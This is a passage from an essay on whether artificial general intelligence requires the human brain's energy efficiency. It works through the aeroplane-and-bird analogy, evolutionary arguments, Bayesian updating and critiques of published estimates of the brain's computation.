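Kokotajlo also found that the first aeroplanes did need engines with a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. With a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, he collected the ratios of historical engines, mostly from before 1910, and plotted them by date beside the ratio for bird muscle. The engines improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched the muscle, as Kokotajlo had guessed before he saw the data. He concluded that the decade in which the aeroplane was invented depended on progress in engines, while insight and experiment determined who invented it.

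The physics explains why a weak engine could keep an aeroplane on the ground when a thirsty one could not. The power needed for level flight at speed v is

P = m g v / (η × L/D)

where η is now the share of the engine's output that the propellers turn into thrust. Suppose an aircraft weighs 300 kilograms with its pilot and flies at 15 metres per second, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 and propellers that are 75% efficient. It needs about 7,400 watts. If the engine can weigh no more than 80 kilograms, it has to deliver at least 92 watts per kilogram. An engine with half that ratio would have to weigh 160 kilograms, and the heavier aircraft would then need still more power. Adding a second engine doesn't help much, because the aircraft has to lift that one too. An engine that burns three times as much fuel only has to land sooner.

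Even so, aircraft can fly with less power per kilogram than bird muscle delivers. Kokotajlo notes that human muscle, at its best, delivers roughly a tenth as much, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. The aircraft was very light and flew slowly on enormous wings, which cut the power it needed. A few years earlier, Moravec had given human-powered flight as an example of how "heartbreakingly difficult" flying is without enough power. Good design and engine power can each make up for a lack of the other. The designs of 1903 became good enough roughly when engines matched the power per kilogram of bird muscle.

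The engine data also have gaps, because Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. For most of the steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes them look heavier for their power than they were. The line for bird muscle comes from a single species, though Kokotajlo thinks doubling or halving it would change little. A bigger limitation is that flight was invented only once. Knowledge of wings and steering improved over the same decades as engines, so a graph of engines alone can't show how much each contributed. The graph is therefore compatible with Hayes and Ford's view that flight came mainly from better understanding.

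### Which property of the brain is like engine power?

If the brain's energy efficiency is like a bird's fuel economy, machines can do without it. But if it is more like the power of a bird's muscles, machines may have to come close to it before they can achieve AGI at all.

People who have used the analogy compare engine power to different things. Moravec compared it to computing speed. Kokotajlo compared it to the size of a neural network and how long it trains, and suggested that a network as large as a human brain, trained for a human lifetime, would be roughly equivalent to an engine that matched bird muscle. A much stronger engine would have made a workable flying machine easier to design, but it would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's design work. Likewise, Kokotajlo did not mean that any network design would work if it were made large enough. Someone who thinks AGI requires energy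 efficiency is in effect proposing it as a third counterpart to engine power.

We can test that proposal by asking whether a machine can make up for a shortfall by using more of something else. An aeroplane has to lift its own engine, so a bigger engine adds weight. But a data centre's owners can make up for inefficient chips by installing more of them and buying more electricity, and the extra chips don't make the others work any worse. Energy efficiency therefore looks much more like fuel economy for a machine in a data centre, but more like engine power for a robot or drone, which has to carry its own battery.

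Poor fuel economy can still make a journey impossible. In 1919 a Vickers Vimy made the first non-stop aeroplane flight across the Atlantic. It had to carry all its fuel from the start, so an aircraft that burned fuel too quickly could not have made the crossing. The Vimy's score was about four times the Wright Flyer's but only a thirteenth of the albatross's, so the crossing required some efficiency, but far less than the bird's.

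In the same way, a machine that needed a thousand times the power of a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which a small office building could supply. A machine that needed a billion times as much would draw 20 gigawatts, about 20 times the capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks. At some point between these, poor efficiency becomes an obstacle rather than just an expense. That point depends on how much computing AGI takes, which cannot be worked out from the flight analogy.

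The crucial property of birds would have been hard to identify in advance. Engineers before 1903 could estimate an aeroplane's power needs from its weight and drag, but Kokotajlo suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that energy efficiency or flight control would hold aviation back for a long time. He says neither did, because energy efficiency was not necessary enough and flight control was not difficult enough. He also chose power-to-weight ratio as the key variable more than a century after the first powered flight.

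Nobody has an equation for intelligence comparable to the power equation for flight. Kokotajlo cites evidence that larger neural networks perform better, which supports his choice of size and training time as variables, but this trend does not show how much of either is enough. Moravec's forecast shows that a plausible choice of variable does not guarantee an accurate prediction. Even if computing speed was the right variable, he was wrong about how much of it machines would need to equal humans, or about when they would have it.

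### Where intelligence may differ from flight

Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but intelligence covers many tasks, and AGI by definition must do essentially all the intellectual ones. On this view, an aeroplane is like a chess program rather than AGI, because it does only one of the things birds do.

Hayes and Ford would reply that flight is many tasks too. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but they doubted that one would ever land on a tree branch or scoop a fish out of the ocean. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, a satirical essay written partly by the language model GPT-3, takes this idea further. It calls birds the only "general flight" machines and faults planes for never having thrown a goat off a cliff, as an eagle can. The essay mocks people who judge AI by how closely it matches human abilities and overlook what it can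 already do.

If general flight means doing everything a bird does in the air, however, the Wright Flyer did not achieve it, and its success is no precedent for a machine with every human intellectual ability. A narrower form of the analogy still holds, because the things aeroplanes still can't do give no support to the idea that they lacked energy efficiency. A large aeroplane can't land on a branch because of its size, speed and rigid wings, and better fuel economy would not help. But these limits do show that a machine can do part of what an animal does extremely well without getting any closer to doing the rest.

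Another objection is that AI, unlike an aeroplane, gains nothing by using more energy than its biological counterpart. Aeroplanes use more energy than birds partly because they do a different and more demanding job. The Wright Flyer carried a person, which no bird could do, and a Boeing 747 carries hundreds of people across an ocean. A brain, according to the objection, can do everything that AI does.

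The second half of this objection is doubtful. The server that Luo and colleagues tested handled 16 new chat requests every second, and no person can hold that many conversations. Hayes and Ford said as early as 1995 that machines surpass human intelligence in some ways and lag behind it in others. In any case, the objection is about value rather than possibility, so it belongs with the affordability claim, where it has some force. Inefficient aeroplanes could still succeed commercially because birds can't carry passengers, but an employer who finds an AGI too expensive can hire a person.

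### The ox, the car and the cart

Stiefel and Coggan offer an analogy that supports the opposite view. A car is very different from an ox, they write, but both must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. They conclude that an artificial superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than people, would need some minimum amount of energy whatever its design.

This is correct for carts, as long as "work" means the energy delivered to the cart. Pulling a cart 10 kilometres against a resistance of 500 newtons takes 5 million joules, whatever pulls it. An ox that turns a tenth of the energy in its feed into pulling would need 50 million joules of feed, while a car whose engine turns a quarter of the energy in petrol into pulling would need 20 million joules of petrol, plus whatever it takes to move the car itself. Both need at least the 5 million joules delivered to the cart, but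 the total energy they use can differ widely.

Even the minimum work needed to move a cart depends on its resistance, so greasing the axles to halve the resistance also halves the work over the same distance. Similarly, gravity fixes how much lift an aircraft of a given weight needs, but drag depends on the aircraft's shape, so two aircraft of the same weight can need very different amounts of energy for the same journey. A better wing reduces the work required without any change to the engine.

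To apply the analogy to minds, Stiefel and Coggan need something that stays fixed, as distance and resistance do for the cart. They choose the amount of computation, which their definition of equal intelligence already fixes, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming, which would be like greasing the axle. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, as in the flight analogy, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computing. If that is right, less efficient hardware must use more energy, and they estimate that it would need more power than the United States can generate.

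The ox and the car illustrate this premise but give no reason to believe it. An engineer can measure the force on a cart with a spring balance, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how much computation it takes to write a contract or prove a theorem. Computer scientists also regularly find ways to solve the same problem in fewer steps.

### How much one case can support

The Wright Flyer flew without matching a bird's energy efficiency, so it is a counterexample to the general rule that machines can't do what an animal does until they are as efficient. Anyone who still argues that artificial general intelligence needs the brain's efficiency has to explain why intelligence should be an exception, as Stiefel and Coggan try to do.

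Flight is a single case, so it is weak evidence about what will happen with AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for reasoning from few examples, estimates the chance of success in the next case as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). With no cases the estimate is one half, and one success in one case raises it only to two thirds. Even this small rise assumes that flight was picked at random from similar cases. But people remember flight because it succeeded, and they seldom discuss the abilities of animals that engineers have failed to reproduce.

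Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence for his own view of when advanced AI will arrive. He says he would like a fuller study of other attempts to build something that already existed in nature, and he thinks flight would become strong evidence if it turned out to be typical.

Computing provides a closer case. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It ran on a supercomputer that drew far more power than the brain's 20 watts or so, and both players had the same time on the clock, so it used far more energy than Kasparov's brain did. Stiefel and Coggan accept that AI has arguably reached superhuman intelligence in chess, but reply that a highly formal game is very different from finding one's way around the real world. That is a fair reason not to treat chess as a model for all intellectual work, but Deep Blue still outperformed a brain at a task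 people had long regarded as a test of intellect, without matching the brain's energy efficiency.

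## What an efficient brain shows about what intelligence needs

Kokotajlo uses flight as an illustration, but his main argument is about evolution and doesn't depend on it. He supposes that advanced AI is easy, and that a simple neural network ten times the size of his own brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. His brain would still look the way it does, he points out, because evolution would have made it compact, intricate and energy-efficient anyway. Its efficiency is therefore almost no evidence that a machine has to be efficient too.

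He was writing about transformative AI, forecasters' term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term includes some systems that fall short of AGI, such as very powerful research tools. His reasoning applies equally to AGI because it depends on what shaped the brain, not on what the machine is for.

### Why evolution would save energy anyway

The most direct reason is that more neurons need more food. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the 86 billion neurons of a human brain use 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts, somewhat more than the usual estimate of 20. Ten times as many neurons would need about 5,200 kilocalories a day, twice what the whole body uses now. If only the cortex were enlarged tenfold, it would use about 2,500 by itself. Since primate brains grow by adding neurons of roughly constant size, a brain with ten times as many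 neurons would also weigh about 15 kilograms. Kokotajlo mentions that such a large head would reduce mobility and be difficult to get through the birth canal.

Children would fare worse, because a child's brain can take more than 60% of the energy the body uses at rest, according to *From fossils to mind*. A brain ten times as large would need six times as much energy as the child's whole body now uses at rest. A mutation that gave a smaller brain the same ability would have been a great advantage, even if the larger, simpler brain would have worked just as well.

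An animal with a childhood ten times as long faces predators and accidents for ten times as long before it can reproduce, so evolution favours building in some behaviour as instinct. Training an AI model for longer takes more data, chips and electricity, but it doesn't carry this risk of early death.

Evolution's search for better designs, by contrast, takes almost no extra resources. Animals reproduce in their millions for millions of generations anyway, with slight differences in their wiring, and the better circuits tend to spread. *Metabolic changes in schizophrenia and human brain evolution* (2008) argues, however, that the two million years since the human brain began to expand left little time for optimisation, and that the brain may be running close to the limit of its metabolic capacities. But most of the brain's energy-saving features are probably much older than that. *Evolutionary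 neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) describes a persistent pressure on nervous systems to balance computing capacity against limited energy and space, and notes that human neurons follow the same basic metabolic principles as those of other species.

Kokotajlo gives two further reasons, which explain the brain's complexity better than they explain its efficiency. The first is that evolved creatures are often hard to understand, even where a simple design would do. Buzzards glide for miles without flapping by riding rising air currents, but before the aeroplane, people who watched them thought they drew some mysterious lift from the air. The second is that a brain without instincts might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore exist to direct its abilities towards survival and offspring,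 and a machine could do without that part.

### How much the observation should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes "almost no evidence" more exact. The hypothesis needs careful wording first. "AGI needs the brain's efficiency" takes its standard from the brain, so if brains had been wasteful the standard would have been easier to meet. A better version fixes the level: general intelligence needs roughly the efficiency that human brains in fact have. Call this N, and let E be the observation that the human brain is that efficient. Then

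odds of N after E = odds of N before E × P(E | N) / P(E | not N)

where P(E | N) is the probability of finding an efficient brain if N is true.

If N is true, an intelligent brain would almost have to be efficient, so suppose that P(E | N) is 99%. If N is false, evolution would still have favored an efficient brain because it needs less food, so suppose that P(E | not N) is 95%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a 20% prior probability of N to 20.7%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Lowering the 95% to 70% raises the ratio to 1.4 and the updated probability to 26%.

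The calculation doesn't show that N is false. Someone who has other reasons to think N is 60% likely should move to 61%, and they now have to defend those reasons.

The ratio would be large only if efficient brains were unlikely to evolve when intelligence didn't require them. If P(E | not N) were only 10%, the ratio would be 9.9 and the same 20% would rise to 71%. The probability might be that low if animals had plenty of spare energy, but food was scarce enough to limit brain size across the vertebrates, as van Schaik and colleagues argue. It could also be that low if efficient circuits were so hard to find that evolution reached them only in lineages whose intelligence depended on them. In that case, only clever species should have efficient brains.

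Comparisons between species mostly count against the idea that general intelligence comes from energy-efficient neurons. In Herculano-Houzel's data, the average human neuron uses 5.4 billionths of a micromole of glucose a minute, slightly more than the average mouse neuron's 5.2 billionths. Pigeons have much less general intelligence than people, but their neurons use about a third of the energy of mammalian ones, according to brain scans of awake and anaesthetised birds reported in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022).

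Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, more than researchers have counted in any other mammal, including elephants and whales with much larger brains. An animal can support more neurons if each one uses less energy. Crows and parrots, with brains of 10 to 20 grams, can match chimpanzees, whose brains weigh 400 grams. Low-energy neurons may be part of the explanation, although the Bochum team measured only pigeons. A data centre's owners, by contrast, can buy more capacity.

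Energy use per synapse gives mixed evidence on whether efficiency and intelligence rose together. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (2012) reports that each synapse in the cortex may use only a fifth or a sixth as much glucose in monkeys and humans as in rats or cats. If synapses do most of the brain's computing, this could be a sign that the two rose together. But the figure is about the same in rhesus monkeys and humans, so it can't explain what people can do and monkeys can't. All of these measurements are also of components, and nobody has compared the energy that different species use to solve the same problem.

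### A test for arguments from the brain

Kokotajlo generalises the point to any property that is important to the brain, slow to evolve and still missing from machines. There would be many such properties even if advanced AI were close, so listing them does little to show that it is far off.

Anyone arguing from X therefore has to show both that advanced AI probably needs X and that engineers won't obtain it fairly soon after they have networks of sufficient size and training. The second claim is harder to support than it looks, because engineers can use computers to search for designs faster than evolution did. They can also make the design problem easier by using larger networks, and borrow ideas from biology.

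The claim that AGI is impossible without the brain's energy efficiency depends entirely on whether that efficiency is necessary. If it is, it remains a prerequisite whether engineers take two years to achieve it or fifty. Only someone forecasting when AGI will arrive also has to establish how long that will take.

Applied to energy, the argument has three premises. The first, which is not in dispute, is that a brain does the full range of human intellectual work on about 20 watts. The second is that machines use more energy for the same output, which is true of learning and of many long tasks, but not of producing ordinary conversation on a busy server. The third is that no machine can be an AGI until it closes this gap, and nothing so far supports it. The brain would be efficient whether or not the third premise were true, and high energy use makes a machine more expensive to run without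 showing that it is less intelligent.

In a later online exchange about the brain's efficiency, Kokotajlo agreed that a billionfold gap would be a problem, but thought a thousandfold one would not. He compared energy efficiency to "cheese efficiency". An AGI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable either, but nobody forecasts AI by asking how much cheese it will need. The person he was arguing with accepted both numbers but objected to calling energy irrelevant when it could rule out some designs. Even on that view, AGI needs only some minimum efficiency, which could be far below the brain's. Stiefel and Coggan offer the kind of independent evidence the test calls for by arguing that intelligence takes a fixed amount of computation, which they say puts the minimum out of reach.

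A forecaster who argues that energy use puts AGI far off must also assume that engineers will take a long time to achieve whatever efficiency is necessary. Olin-Ammentorp's trend suggests otherwise for components, since a digital multiplication could match the energy efficiency of a synaptic operation within about ten years. Kokotajlo thinks a decent case can be made that some kinds of efficiency are both necessary and slow to achieve, but he illustrates this with data efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs, rather than energy efficiency.

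### What scarcity may have forced evolution to find

Scarce energy may have shaped how the brain thinks as well as how much power it uses. A small brain can't store every case it meets, so it may have had to find general rules. Neurons with only enough energy to fire rarely may have had to represent the world compactly. If general intelligence depends on discoveries like these, it has a common cause with the brain's efficiency, and designers with a gigawatt available might never face the pressure that led to those discoveries.

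This is speculation, but Kokotajlo's argument doesn't exclude it. In his thought experiment, he asks what brains would look like if a large, simple network were enough, while this speculation supposes that it isn't. Padamsey and colleagues' study of hungry mice is a small piece of evidence against it, since saving energy made the mice's vision worse. But the mice adapted within a few weeks, and hunger over millions of years may have had different effects.

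Even if scarcity did force such discoveries, AGI would need the discoveries, not the low energy use. A machine could find general rules and still run on chips that waste most of their electricity. This objection therefore supports the missing-algorithms claim but offers little support for the impossibility claim. Designers are also short of memory, money and good data, which could push them towards some of the same solutions.

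Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay worried that intelligence may be much harder to design than flight, because insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, while only one species has evolved human-level intelligence. The energy large brains use could also explain this rarity. If a bigger brain seldom helps an animal find enough extra food to fuel it, few lineages will evolve one, however simple the design. Rarity alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a machine with a reliable power supply would avoid only the energy problem.

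Kokotajlo argued that evolution was never under pressure to minimise total computing. He was replying to another reader, who assumed that evolution had got as much ability as possible from a given amount of computing, so engineers should expect to do worse than the brain. Larger brains and longer childhoods each carried their own dangers, he answered, so evolution limited each separately. For all anyone knew, he wrote, a brain a thousand times smaller with ten times the training would have been much better. If he is right, the brain may be extremely energy-efficient and still take more total computing than intelligence requires.

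### Whether a bigger network can replace a better one

Kokotajlo's case still depends on the claim that size and training can replace refinement. He argues that computing power can substitute for insight, partly because researchers can use it to search for good designs, but more importantly because more designs will work when more of it is available, so finding one takes less ingenuity. If a network as large as a brain, trained for a human lifetime, is not enough, researchers can try ten times the parameters and ten times the training, and then increase both tenfold again.

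This substitution uses a lot of energy. The arithmetic in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training, so each of Kokotajlo's steps multiplies it by 100. Starting from a run of 50 gigawatt-hours, one step on the same hardware would take 5,000 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 570 megawatts for a year. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks has enough power for that, but a second step would take 55 such data centres. A machine can do without the brain's efficiency, but replacing insight with size would soon require more electricity than is available unless chips or algorithms improve.

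Kokotajlo's own illustration of the claim also contained an error. He wrote that with engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown in very crude machines, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright. The belief that it does is known as the pendulum rocket fallacy. Kokotajlo conceded the error and later wrote that the embarrassment had made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights. He still thought the general point was sound.

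Nuclear fusion is a harder case for Kokotajlo. When a reader raised it with him, decades of work had still not produced a fusion power station, even though researchers had known early on that the important variables were temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, and stronger magnets had seemed enough to solve the remaining problems.

AI companies have meanwhile tested the claim about size at enormous expense. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AGI, then estimated when that much would be available. Her central date was in the 2050s. Alexander finds that AI has improved since then largely through more computing, that the relation between computing and performance has mostly held, and that no new paradigm has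 replaced the old one. The largest change he identifies came around 2024, when models began to do more computing when answering, but he considers this too small to count as a new paradigm.

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about algorithms. She expected effective computing, meaning raw computing multiplied by how productively algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because raw computing grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms made it 3.0 times as productive. Over five years, those rates multiply raw computing by about 600 and its productivity by about 240. Because AI developers were improving both at once, they never tested larger networks without better algorithms. This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's view that missing ingredients tend to turn up as networks grow, but weaker evidence that a simple network would have been enough by itself. Expressing a better algorithm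 as a multiple of computing also assumes that more computing could have done the same job.

How much computing AGI needs is still disputed. Alexander thinks that Cotra's comparisons with biology averaged out to something reasonable, and that correcting the growth rates brings the forecast for AGI forward to about 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the computing needed was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that when Kokotajlo built on Cotra's model, he replaced the biological comparisons with his own estimates of what AGI would take.

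## The claim that intelligence takes a fixed amount of computation

If we knew how much computing general intelligence takes, we could work out how efficient a machine has to be. Suppose any machine that matches a person has to perform at least C operations a second, whatever its design, and its chips use e joules for each one. Then it draws at least

P = C × e

watts. Engineers can measure e, so people who disagree about this argument mostly disagree about C.

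### Forty doublings

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would draw more than 10 trillion watts, which was within a factor of two of all the power humanity used at the time. He put the brain's power use at 10 watts, a trillion times less, which is a gap of about 40 doublings. Computing per watt had been doubling about every three years, so he expected computers to take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. He also thought it extremely unlikely that engineers could achieve 40 doublings without changing the way computers compute. He saw no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, so his claim was about when one could be built.

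Even on these figures, artificial general intelligence would not require computers to match the brain's energy efficiency. Reducing the power needed from 10 terawatts to a gigawatt, as drawn by the machine with its own power station, would take only a ten-thousandfold improvement in efficiency. That is about 13 doublings, or 40 years at Krauss's rate.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that the doubling time was wrong. A study of past computers had put it at 1.57 years, which cuts the 120 years to 63 and the 40 years to 21. The trend could slow down, but Sandberg's other objections don't depend on it.

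Sandberg was not sure what model of the brain Krauss had used, so he worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. The computers then in use averaged about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, and at that rate 10 terawatts is enough for 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Most published estimates for the brain were lower. In the only comparable one he knew of, even individual protein molecules might count as computing elements. Graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, and Sandberg doubted that this was only a hundred-billionth of what a brain does. The average also included many old machines. A good graphics chip of the time used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, so 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would have drawn 16 gigawatts on such chips, rather than 10 terawatts.

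Sandberg next objected that a machine can leave out biological detail. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard description of how charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOPs to simulate one millisecond. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. If only the neuron's pattern of firing matters, the simpler model may do the same job with about a ninetieth of the arithmetic.

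Some tasks don't require anything like a neuron. Sandberg notes that a computer can sort or add up a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, and a 100-watt computer that finishes in 100 microseconds uses 0.01 joules.

Computers are well suited to sorting, so this example can't show that drafting a contract would take them as little energy. But it does show that a brain can use millions of times more energy on a task than the task requires. Sandberg concluded that the brain proves a system can think on 20 watts, but that other systems might be far more or far less efficient, and that nobody can say which until they understand intelligence.

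### From mouse cortex to 10¹⁵ watts

Stiefel and Coggan make a more careful version of the argument, starting from a real simulation. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland has been building a biologically realistic simulation of a whole mouse brain, including its molecules, cells and circuits. Simulating 10 million neurons of cortex took 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and about 270 kilowatts. A mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, which brings their estimate to 2.7 gigawatts.

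The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Stiefel and Coggan therefore multiply the gap by 30,000. This seems fair, because a machine that slow can't do a person's job at a person's pace.

They then put the result into an equation for the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need:

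E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain, which they take to be 12 watts. A computer needs f times as much power as a brain for the same computation, and they set f at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often compare the gap between a superintelligence and us to the gap between us and the great apes.

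With G = 1, the equation gives about 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan set G at 8 billion in their main estimate, because they think a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity as a whole. That gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the sun's total output.

Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, but the paper mistakenly prints 9 × 10⁸ and uses that figure in later calculations. Stiefel and Coggan's other numbers confirm the lower value. They estimate that one second of simulated human thought takes 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, and a brain uses 12 joules in a second, so f should be between 6 and 7 × 10¹². Correcting the error divides their results by four. One brain with s = 3 would still need about 240 terawatts, or 200 times American capacity, so the error does not affect their conclusion.

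### What happens when f changes

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put in other values, and predict that any reasonable set will still give far more power than a large industrial nation has. The prediction is easy to test for a single brain with s = 3:

| f | Where the value comes from | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ | As printed | 970 terawatts |
| 6.8 × 10¹² | With the division corrected | 240 terawatts |
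| 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | As printed, with a thousandfold saving | 970 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000 | Illustration | 36 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Illustration | 36 kilowatts |
| 1 | Energy parity | 36 watts |

The thousandfold saving is Stiefel and Coggan's own estimate of what a machine might gain by copying the brain without its precise biological detail. They write that this would reduce the energy problem but not solve it. For a single brain, though, the saving already brings the power needed below the 1,200 gigawatts of American generating capacity. Correcting the division lowers it to about 240 gigawatts, which is still absurd for one machine but no longer impossible.

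At f = 1,000 the machine needs only 36 kilowatts. An AGI only has to match a person, so s is 1 and it would need 12 kilowatts. A superintelligence that had to outdo all 8 billion people at once (G = 8 billion) would need 290 gigawatts even if it were as efficient as the brain. But an AGI has to be able to do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, which doesn't require doing all of it simultaneously.

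So the result depends mainly on f, which combines the efficiency of the chips with the amount of computing:

f = C × e / E_brain

The Blue Brain computer used about 185 trillionths of a joule per operation, about 15 times as much as the supercomputer Frontier. That accounts for only a small part of the 13 digits in f. The rest comes from C, because the simulation would need about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s if it were scaled up to a human brain and run at full speed.

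This figure is the computation needed to reproduce biology in detail, which can be far more than is needed to do what the biology does. Suppose an engineer simulates a pocket calculator by tracking the voltage in each of its 5,000 transistors. If an addition lasts 1,000 time steps and each transistor takes ten operations per step, the simulation performs 50 million operations to add two numbers, although addition itself takes far fewer. Much more of the detail may matter in neurons than in transistors, but someone has to show how much.

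### Ruling out shortcuts

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection, so they insist on the same amount of computation rather than the same structure. A neuron's response to its inputs is complicated, and they are certain that the simplified units and connections in many models will not suffice. Their example of a "shortcut" is 20,000 lines of very clever code. They write that clever algorithms are "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable and therefore not truly intelligent."

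This has some merit, since programs written for one purpose tend to fail outside it, and a machine can imitate the results of thought without being able to think. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up.

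However, the diary example is about reproducing a particular person, which AGI doesn't require. And if clever algorithms fail because they are inflexible, the requirement is flexibility, and a flexible algorithm that used little computation would meet it. Stiefel and Coggan rule out such an algorithm by assuming that intelligence takes "equivalent computational complexity", which is the point they need to show. Twenty thousand lines of code is also a poor description of modern AI, because a neural network's complexity is mostly in the billions of numbers it learns from data, and the program that runs it can be quite short.

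Sandberg's check on Krauss also works here. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the 27-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues tested would need about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s to write at the speed of human speech. That is about a trillionth of Stiefel and Coggan's figure of 4.4 × 10²³. They count written text as a limited domain, and they are right that success in one domain doesn't make a machine as intelligent as a person. But if their figure is correct and the model is not taking a shortcut, producing fluent language takes only about a trillionth of the brain's computation, which is hard to believe. If the model is taking a shortcut, then shortcuts can save a great deal of computation on at least one important human ability.

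Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation a task takes. Each year it takes about a third as much as the year before, based on the growth rates in Scott Alexander's review. A fixed requirement might still exist at some lower level, but AI developers evidently haven't reached it.

### Counting operations inside a neuron

The deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached a large value of C without relying on a simulation. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), he wrote that simulations reproduce the brain's electrical activity without showing what it means. He considered them unreliable evidence about the future of AI because they have no memories and recognise no objects.

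Dettmers looked instead at how neurons process signals. A neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce electrical spikes of their own. He argued that this makes a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, a type of AI model often used to recognise images. From this he estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound because it left out genes, proteins and non-neuronal cells, among other things. He concluded that superhuman AI was unlikely this century. He has since made a stronger claim, based on the physical limits of chips.

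The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took the estimate apart term by term. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, writes it as:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

The first two numbers are the number of neurons in the brain and how many times per second a simulation updates each one. The first bracket covers 10,000 synapses per neuron, each at the five most recent time steps. The second covers 50 dendrites with five branches each, also at five time steps.

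Byrnes objects mainly to multiplying the brackets together. Doing so counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are far from most branches. A simulation could process each synapse, then add up the effects branch by branch. That would take about 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer.

He makes a similar point about time. Multiplying five steps by five steps means considering 25 combinations of past moments. A simulation could instead update a running record of each neuron's state, much as a bank updates a balance without adding up every past payment again. Because most synapses are silent at any moment, skipping them could cut computation by roughly another factor of ten.

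Byrnes puts the combined reduction at a factor of about 50,000. He asks readers not to treat Dettmers's figure divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, since he was only showing that the original figure was too high. In December 2025 he added a note that he was more confident of this objection than ever. He agrees that simulating the brain's algorithms takes a lot of computation by ordinary standards, but leaves open whether it does by the standards of a large data centre.

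Dettmers argued against the hope that AGI could need less computing than the brain. He said evolution optimises most strongly whatever uses most of an animal's energy, so the brain probably gets the best information processing possible from the food available. He also called the promise of better algorithms unfalsifiable, because people can prove it only by succeeding. But the brain's design is at best optimal for cells running on food, and Kokotajlo's point that evolution was never under pressure to minimise total computing applies here too. Anyone who says AGI is impossible also needs a reason to think that no better algorithm exists, even if those hoping to find one may have no proof that it does.

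Performing 10²¹ operations a second is no longer implausible. At Frontier's efficiency, it would take about 13 gigawatts. But the better low-precision AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison perform around 3.5 trillion operations per joule. At that rate, the computing would take about 300 megawatts, less than a third of what the largest data centre can draw. Dettmers would rightly point out that it would be hard for memory and networks to supply data fast enough to keep so many chips busy.

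### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough attempt to estimate C is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that Ajeya Cotra later used in her forecast. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gives most weight to a method that estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do what the brain does.

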